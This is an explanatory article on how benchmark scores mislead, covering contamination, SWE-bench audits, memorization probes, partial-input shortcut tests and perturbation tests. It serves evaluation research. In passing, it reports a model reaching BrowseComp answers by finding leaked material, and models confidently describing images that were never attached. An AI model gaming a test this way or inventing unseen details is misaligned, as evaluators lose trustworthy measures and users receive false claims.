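If a model remembers 30% of a benchmark's items and answers them with 95% accuracy, and its accuracy on the rest is 50%, it scores $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 63.5\%$. If the remembered items are no easier than the others, it would have scored 50% without its memory, so contamination has added 13.5 points. In general, the gain is $c(m-a)$, where $c$ is the fraction of items remembered, $m$ is the accuracy on those items, and $a$ is the accuracy the model would have without memory. The gain shrinks as the model gets better at the task, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 1.5 points from the same memories. Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking, since the 50% model outscores an uncontaminated one that solves 60% of the items.

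Anyone who knew $c$ and $m$ could calculate $a$ from the score, but people outside the company that trained the model rarely know either. If $m$ is 95%, a model that scores 63.5% could have a true accuracy of 56% and have memorized 20% of the items, or have a true accuracy of 42.5% and have memorized 40%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of contamination by deliberately training models on test questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on worked solutions to ordinary problems and to half the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 47.2% on those benchmarks, compared with 38.4% after similar training without the test questions.

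### How SWE-bench Verified scores a code fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes contamination in a benchmark that AI developers had routinely used when announcing new models. It also describes a mismatch between the scoring rule and the task description, which made the contamination matter more.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each problem, someone had reported a fault or asked for a feature in an "issue", and a programmer had changed the code in response. A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that change, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that will decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on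 the old code, and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

SWE-bench describes its task as "resolve this issue" but scores it as "pass these tests". These are the same task only if code passes the tests exactly when it resolves the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and found many where the two differed. It kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

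By February 2026, the best score on these 500 problems had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

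OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the 500 regardless of the state of the other 362. A model that followed every issue description exactly, and failed all 82 problems as a result, could score at most 83.6%. The best models had already scored within three points of that.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to use the notes on data types in a program's code. The original programmer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though it doesn't appear in the issue. A model that adds the feature correctly but without a function of that name fails, because the tests stop with an import error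 before checking any diagram.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description left out. (The remaining 5.1% had other faults.) In one example from SymPy, an algebra library, a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The task description covers only this fault, but the programmer's change dealt with three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often corrected the missing root and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

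### Passing by remembering

Narrow and wide tests can only make scores on SWE-bench Verified too low, so they don't explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these problems concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests call for a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had perhaps introduced such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then added it. Django's public release notes list `edit_only` as new in version 4.1. It is hard to see how a model could have worked out that name from the issue alone.

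On problems like this, the task that the hidden tests check differs from the written description. It is roughly to change the code as the original programmer did, in the respects that the tests happen to cover. A model can fail by doing what the issue described, or pass by remembering the original change. Similarly, the surest way to give the "right" answer for a mislabelled pair in an entailment dataset is to have seen the label. As models improve and run out of sound problems to solve, more of their further gains must come from faulty ones. GPT-5.2's 31 successes account for 6.2 points of its score, though some may come more from a good guess about a project's conventions than from memory.

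To test directly whether models had memorized the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each of the 500 problems. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem's ID, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to find a prompt that would draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated how much new detail emerged, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much information itself.

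All three models remembered parts of the original code or its fix. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of an issue about Django making a needless database query when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the reference fix adds, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, though GPT-5.2 put the lines slightly too early, before a step that can fill in the username. Claude Opus 4.5, asked about a change to the astronomy library Astropy, named the right file and method and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The fix had deleted that comment and the code below it, so the quotation is evidence that Opus remembered Astropy's old source code, and weaker evidence that it had seen the fix. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of another Django problem, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers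 where it belongs.

These hand-picked examples show that the models had already seen some of the material, but not how many of the 500 problems they remembered or how many points this added to their scores.

### What happened to the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks built in a similar way. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder signs of remembering the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and none had reproduced a complete reference fix.

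The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark, examined with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests lenient enough to pass incomplete work. One task requires that people be able to join a discussion site by invitation without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task has tests that a correct solution would fail. The original programmers mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests they wrote at the time require the wrong result.

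SWE-bench Verified also has tests that accept wrong fixes, which an audit of the problems o3 failed was unlikely to catch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems which found that, on average, 7.8% of the fixes scored as correct on Verified were wrong. It also cites a manual analysis of 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 system on SWE-bench, which found that 32.67% of the issue texts contained the complete solution. In those cases a model could copy the solution from the question without having memorized it.

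The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a new audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all 731), while engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

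The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% in which the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. If nobody could pass those tasks by following the instructions, a model that didn't get lucky or remember the fixes would score at most about 75%, which is less than the best models have scored. Either some of the tasks are easier to pass than the engineers thought (perhaps because a good programmer can guess what a project would want) or the models remember some of the fixes, but we can't tell which from the total score.

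Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score seems the most useful. If a new model gained six points overall but none on the cleaner subset, readers could see that the gain came from the tasks that subset excludes.

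### Fresh questions of the same kind

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets for number of solution steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

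The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral family did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower on GSM1k, solved more than half of the new problems, so it wasn't just repeating remembered answers.

The strong models might have shown no gap because their developers had filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve even unseen problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula $c(m-a)$ predicts the same pattern, since memory adds little to the score of a model that can already solve the problems.

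A parallel set can miss small effects. With 1,205 items and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone can shift a score by more than two points in either direction. The comparison gives only an average and doesn't identify the items a model remembers. It also can't detect training on imitations, because a model trained on thousands of problems written in the style of GSM8k will score higher on both sets. A new set can leak, because testing a company's closed model means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked that way.

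### Probing a model's memory

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to count the remembered problems in SWE-bench Verified. They gave a model each problem's identifying code and a few pieces of the issue, then added more pieces each round. The model had no access to the project's files. After each round, human experts judged whether it had produced any specific detail it hadn't been told. Every model tested showed some sign of a leak on more than 65% of the problems, and produced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The second figure is more convincing, because the experts also counted naming the right file as evidence of a leak, and a model that knows Django well might infer the file from the issue.

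Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that such probes can err both ways. A model may work out a fix that resembles the reference without having seen it, or it may remember the idea of a fix and write it in different code. Their method therefore relies partly on public records. It first asks a model to complete rare, distinctive snippets from a project, to test whether the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three open models whose training data are public, the method rated a contaminated problem above a clean one about 90% of the time.

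Removing the flagged problems lowered the overall success rates of the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified by at most 11.8% in relative terms. The relative drop was more than 20% on problems that would take a person one to four hours. The overall drop was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and only 5.2% by 2025. This suggests that memory has been a modest part of recent scores. However, the remaining problems are often ones whose fixes programmers later removed or rewrote, and they may be easier or harder than the flagged ones. The method also misses fixes that survive only in old copies of a project.

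Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, on the assumption that it will be more confident about items it has seen. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. At first, the best detector had a rating of 89% for telling seen questions from unseen ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. They then briefly trained the model on other problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This made the seen and unseen questions harder to tell apart, yet the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for a clean model given the same training. When they instead contaminated a model that had already learned to write long chains of thought, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. That model had become more confident about the unseen questions as well. A developer could exploit this to cheat,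 so even an honest developer can't prove much by passing the test.

### Questions newer than the model

Questions written after a model's training can't have been in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 programming problems more recent than the model. It solved 17.3% of them, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new problems may be harder, and with 110 items chance alone can shift the score by seven points in either direction. Such sets tend to be small and cover few types of problem, because their makers can only use recent material.

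New test questions can stop being a safeguard against remembered answers once they are published, because later models may train on them. The 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, first appeared in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on public web text up to May 2025 and scored 99.8% on that edition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this score.

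Even when a test's questions are recent, a model that can search the web during the test may find leaked answers. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after its cheating checks showed that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. In the version with several copies of the model working together, the checks flagged 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%.

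### Training gains that came from memory

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model typically writes solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In 2025 researchers reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, even when the rewards were random. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

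Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it supplied the rest word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Given the opening "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", a Qwen model completed the question by asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, then solved it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of each question, it answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly but only 2% of LiveMathBench, a newer set. The difference between the two sets is much better evidence of remembered answers than a single completion.

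Random rewards can help a model that remembers solutions because the training algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than 20% from where it started. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the pushes add up to a rise. A memorised solution consists mostly of tokens that are already likely, so random rewards make it likelier still. Some of the gain came from adapting to a chat format. The Qwen models did badly at first on questions in this format, and much of the training only brought them up to the level they had already shown without that format.

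For a comparison free of contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen on those with 5 and 10. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. They conclude that the earlier results are explained by contamination, not by Qwen's strength in mathematics.

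The evidence that Qwen remembered much of MATH-500 is strong, but this last experiment proves less than they say. The long sums with decimal answers were new to the model, but they also differ from competition problems in other ways, and the rewards were different too, giving partial credit for close answers. The researchers who first reported the effect suggested that random rewards bring out useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code, and those habits may matter less for plain arithmetic. Training on old competition problems with random rewards and testing on new ones of the same difficulty would better show whether the effect comes from memory or from those habits.

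## Questions that can be answered without the information they ask about

A model can correctly answer a test question it has never seen, without doing the task, if a pattern in the question gives the answer away. Researchers call these patterns shortcuts and look for them with partial-input tests.

The tester picks something that the task should require, such as the premise in an entailment pair or the picture in a question about a picture, and removes it from every item. The tester then scores a model on what is left and compares the result with the score on complete items and with chance, which usually means the score for always giving the most common answer. If the missing part was necessary, the score should fall to chance. A model that learns from the benchmark's own examples must be retrained from scratch on examples without that part, while a prompted model only needs to be given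 the incomplete items. In Schlangen's framework, a dataset that a model can solve without the required part is a poor example of its task.

### Entailment without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses in SNLI, the corpus based on photo captions. Without the premise, a reader can't tell whether a hypothesis such as "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" follows from it. The classifier still chose the right label for 67.0% of the test pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

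The workers who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in them that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. To write something definitely true, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. To write something false, they used words such as "nobody" and "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Some of these habits may come from the workers' instructions, whose sample answers included "There are animals outdoors". "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, so length helps predict the label.

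Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten entailment datasets. On six of them, it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. It did best relative to chance on SNLI, with 69.0%. On SICK, whose hypotheses came from rules for rewriting captions, it learned only to guess the most common label.

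Poliak and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of the world and patterns peculiar to a dataset, either of which might let a model succeed without the premise. In one of their datasets, the model had to decide whether someone or something in a sentence was "sentient", and it correctly judged that experts were and a campaign was not. Such knowledge is part of understanding language, even if it isn't inference from a premise. In another dataset, an automatic procedure had replaced words with supposed synonyms, and the bad replacements often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The model seems to have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses are usually not entailed, which is true only of that dataset.

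Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading entailment models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop is consistent with that, but 72.7% is far above chance for the hard items, so the model must have been getting a good deal of information from the premises.

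Deleting the easy items wouldn't repair the dataset. Removing all the contradictions that contain "no" would make the word a clue to the neutral and entailment labels instead. Some easy items are also good inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share patterns of their own.

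### An argument test that turned on "not"

A partial-input test shows that a shortcut exists. Niven and Kao (2019) went further by removing it in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their task, a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the unstated assumption, or warrant, that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

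Google's BERT got 77% right in the best of 20 training runs, while people without training averaged 80%. BERT's score was surprising because it seemed to lack the knowledge of monopolies and search engines that such items require. Niven and Kao found that when only one of the two warrants contained "not", picking that warrant was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, its best run reached 71%.

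They then mirrored each item by negating its claim. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant is the right one. A method that uses only the warrants gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% across the two. After training on the original items, BERT scored 50% on average on the mirrored test set and 53% at best.

Niven and Kao also try to account for all of the original 77%. To the 71%, they add the four points BERT gained from seeing the reason with the warrants and the two from seeing the claim. This sum is weak evidence because it compares the best runs of different models and assumes that the gains don't overlap. The mirrored items are much better evidence because they test a model given the whole argument. The conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" seems right for BERT after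 training on this dataset. But the dataset has only 1,210 training items, many of them with an easy clue, so the experiment doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better examples.

### Questions about a missing picture

In visual question answering, a model gets a picture and a question about it, such as "How many zebras are there?". The paper that introduced the first large dataset for this task, *VQA* (2015), already reported partial-input results for both people and models:

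| | Question only | Question and picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.8% | 83.3% |
| Best model | 50.4% | 57.8% |

Always answering "yes" scores 29.7%. Seeing the picture raised people's scores by more than 42 points and the model's by about seven. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found a similar pattern on DAQUAR, another dataset of questions about pictures. A model without the picture scored 17.2% and the best model with it scored 19.4%, while people without the picture scored 7.9%.

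These figures support Schlangen's remark that people may need an ability for a task even when a model doesn't. If a person scores 80% on the *VQA* questions, we can be fairly sure they looked at the pictures. People hadn't studied thousands of answers beforehand, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them but also makes their scores easier to interpret.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes how a model could answer many questions in the VQA dataset without using the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture and usually asked about things that were in it, such as a clock tower.

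To fix this, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question with 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Workers couldn't do this for 22% of the questions, for example when every banana in the pictures was yellow. With the new pictures added, the score of a question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the score of the best model that was also given the pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

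Goyal and colleagues correctly take the second drop as evidence that models with pictures had also been exploiting the questions. But the difference between each of the three models with pictures and the question-only model hardly changed. For the best model, the difference was 12.2 points on the old test and 12.8 on the new one. The models had been using both the pictures and the questions, and the new pictures made the questions less useful.

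### The Mirage study

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this test on much stronger models. They first asked 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The paper calls this the mirage effect. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on a much larger set of questions.

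Asadi and colleagues then gave four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) six benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images or videos. The instructions stayed the same, so a model without a picture still read that it should answer from the picture provided. For each model and benchmark they calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

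Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues add that in every case, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, which means that every mirage score was above 50%.

Their own counts don't quite bear that out. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, they give enough figures to compare accuracy without images, accuracy with images, and accuracy with images on a "cleaned" set of questions (explained below):

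| Without / with / cleaned | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 / 76.0 / 67.1% | 43.9 / 65.5 / 41.1% | 43.8 / 61.5 / 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 / 68.0 / 68.2% | 49.2 / 65.9 / 39.1% | 44.9 / 63.5 / 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 / 81.0 / 72.8% | 37.9 / 77.8 / 52.3% | 32.1 / 68.8 / 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro has mirage scores of 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, and 47% on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. On every benchmark here, it does worst of the three models without images and best with them, so its lead can't come from better guessing from the text.

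### Allowing for chance

The mirage score leaves out how many questions a model would get right by picking answers at random. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images, or 43.85%, and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is

$$\frac{43.85}{65.5} \approx 67\%.$$

Each question has five options, so random picking would score about 20%, and even that would count as a mirage score of 20 / 65.5, or 31%. To see how much of the model's accuracy above chance survives without images, subtract 20 from both figures:

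$$\frac{43.85 - 20}{65.5 - 20} = \frac{23.85}{45.5} \approx 52\%.$$

For Gemini 3 Pro on the same test, the same correction turns 49% into 31%.

The correction matters even more when questions have fewer options. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. Suppose a model gets 75% right with the scans and guesses at random without them, getting about 50% right. Its mirage score is 67%, even though it has learned nothing from the wording of the questions. Part of the difference between benchmarks may therefore come from their formats. The corrected figures are still far too high for tests that are supposed to require looking at the images, and a score of 43.85% with five options is certainly not due to chance.

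Asadi and colleagues suggest several sources for the rest, including general medical knowledge, patterns in how the questions were written, and contamination. Naming the dataset in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks, which suggests the model had learned something about those datasets.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could score on one benchmark using only patterns in its text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's private test set, the trained model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was released about nine months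 before ReXVQA, so its original training data are unlikely to contain the questions.

This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require looking at X-rays, but much weaker evidence about the models and doctors that scored lower. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it had ample opportunity to learn patterns in how the question writers chose right and wrong options. A radiologist who reads the X-ray doesn't need to know those patterns and had no comparable opportunity to learn them.

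### Telling the model to guess

Makers of visual benchmarks often ask a model to answer the questions without the pictures, then discard the ones it gets right. MMMU-Pro was filtered this way using text-only models, yet GPT-5.1 correctly answered 47.9% of its four-option questions without images.

Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of testing GPT-5.1 without images. In one, they left the image out without comment. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to give its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with the added instruction on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

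They conclude that the model works in two modes, and that it uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as if a picture were there. The instruction might also have changed something simpler, such as how long the model worked on a question before answering. Whatever the cause, a benchmark maker who relies on the guessing instruction will miss questions that a model can answer without the picture.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

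Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. The tester runs every model in a comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them got right, and then scores all the models with images on the rest. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and drop any remaining questions that model gets right. Without this optional step, B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table, and most scores fell, to around 20% on MicroVQA.

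The method also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck, so it does not follow that three-quarters of the questions were bad. If three models each picked among five options at random, at least one would answer correctly on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions.

The method also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. Every model got all of them wrong without the picture, so a model that ignored pictures and repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on them, not 20%. Many of the discarded questions are ones where the picture helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. It got only about 37 right in the cleaned set, so B-Clean must have discarded the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had got them right without images. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned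 set is therefore a poor estimate of how well it reads microscope images.

Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. They were one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, so the swaps could easily be due to chance.

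### Whether a model that has the picture uses it

A model may be able to answer a question either from the picture or from the wording alone. A partial-input test can show that the wording is enough, but not which of the two a model uses when it has both. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% on 960 questions without the image and 57–94% with it, so the model that scored 94% gained at least 34 points from the image.

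Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for entailment. A RoBERTa model they trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy, and another they trained on complete pairs reached 91%. They then took pairs that a simple model had got right, probably by a shortcut, and rewrote the premise to change the right label, keeping the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, but not the new one, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara.

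A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. The full RoBERTa model got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right, while a classifier that only counted words and short phrases in both sentences got 16%, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger say its accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on pairs whose correct answer changed from neutral to entailment. They call a high partial-input score a warning sign, which shows that a model might be ignoring part of its input but not that it is.

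Whether trained models ignore part of their input varies by dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random. The hypothesis is then nearly always unrelated to its premise, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". On RTE, a small entailment dataset, trained models changed their answer at least 97% of the time. On MNLI they changed it only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often still answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for two unrelated sentences. In reading comprehension, models given only part of the input did very well, but models given all of it nearly always detected when a question no longer matched its passage.

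Benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses both sentences. Elazar and colleagues trained Google's T5-large on MNLI twice, the second time adding mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. Both versions scored 89.3% on the benchmark, but the first changed its answer for 71.5% of mismatched pairs and the second for 99.7%. Elazar and colleagues also point out that passing the swap test doesn't prove a model is making inferences. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass, since random pairs seldom do.

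It is harder to tell whether a model used the picture for a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats an answer as suspect if the model gives much the same one without the image, but the two answers may agree simply because both are right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns models that judge where another AI system went wrong, has a cleaner method. It moves a suspected clue elsewhere in the same record and leaves the actual mistake in place. If the model's answer changes, the clue must be the cause.

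### When the test finds no shortcut

If a model scores no better than chance on partial input, the dataset may still have shortcuts that need both parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The two words together give away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
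|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so knowing one code word doesn't help predict the answer. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, a model given only the premises or only the hypotheses can't beat chance, but a model given both can get every item right without understanding any of the words.

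Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun corrected 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". People wouldn't call that a contradiction, but in SNLI children who appear with a camera are usually smiling at it.

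A dataset can also pass a partial-input test because the test was used to build it. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of how a described scene continues, uses wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers, including some given only part of the input, couldn't tell from the right ones. BERT then solved the dataset easily with the full input. It may have understood the scenes better than the simple classifiers, or found patterns that they had missed, and their failure doesn't show which.

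## Changing the items while keeping the task

If a model gets its right answers from memory or from a shortcut, its score should fall when someone changes the items but keeps the task the same. Researchers call this check a perturbation test. In a problem about shopping, a tester can replace the names and numbers, or add a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. A larger change keeps the general procedure but alters a convention, such as using base 9 instead of base 10 for addition. Some testers disguise planning problems, like a puzzle about stacking blocks, by replacing "pick up" and "put down" with made-up verbs while keeping every rule about which move can follow which.

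A perturbation test rules out only methods that depend on what the tester changed. For example, a program that finds a price and a quantity and multiplies them will still solve the problem after any change of names and numbers, but it will fail if the problem includes a discount.

### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at Apple built from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and set conditions to keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a number of children to be whole. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions, and tested 25 models, most of them small. Each prompt began with eight worked examples.

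They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a version called GSM-NoOp with an irrelevant statement in each question. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
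| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

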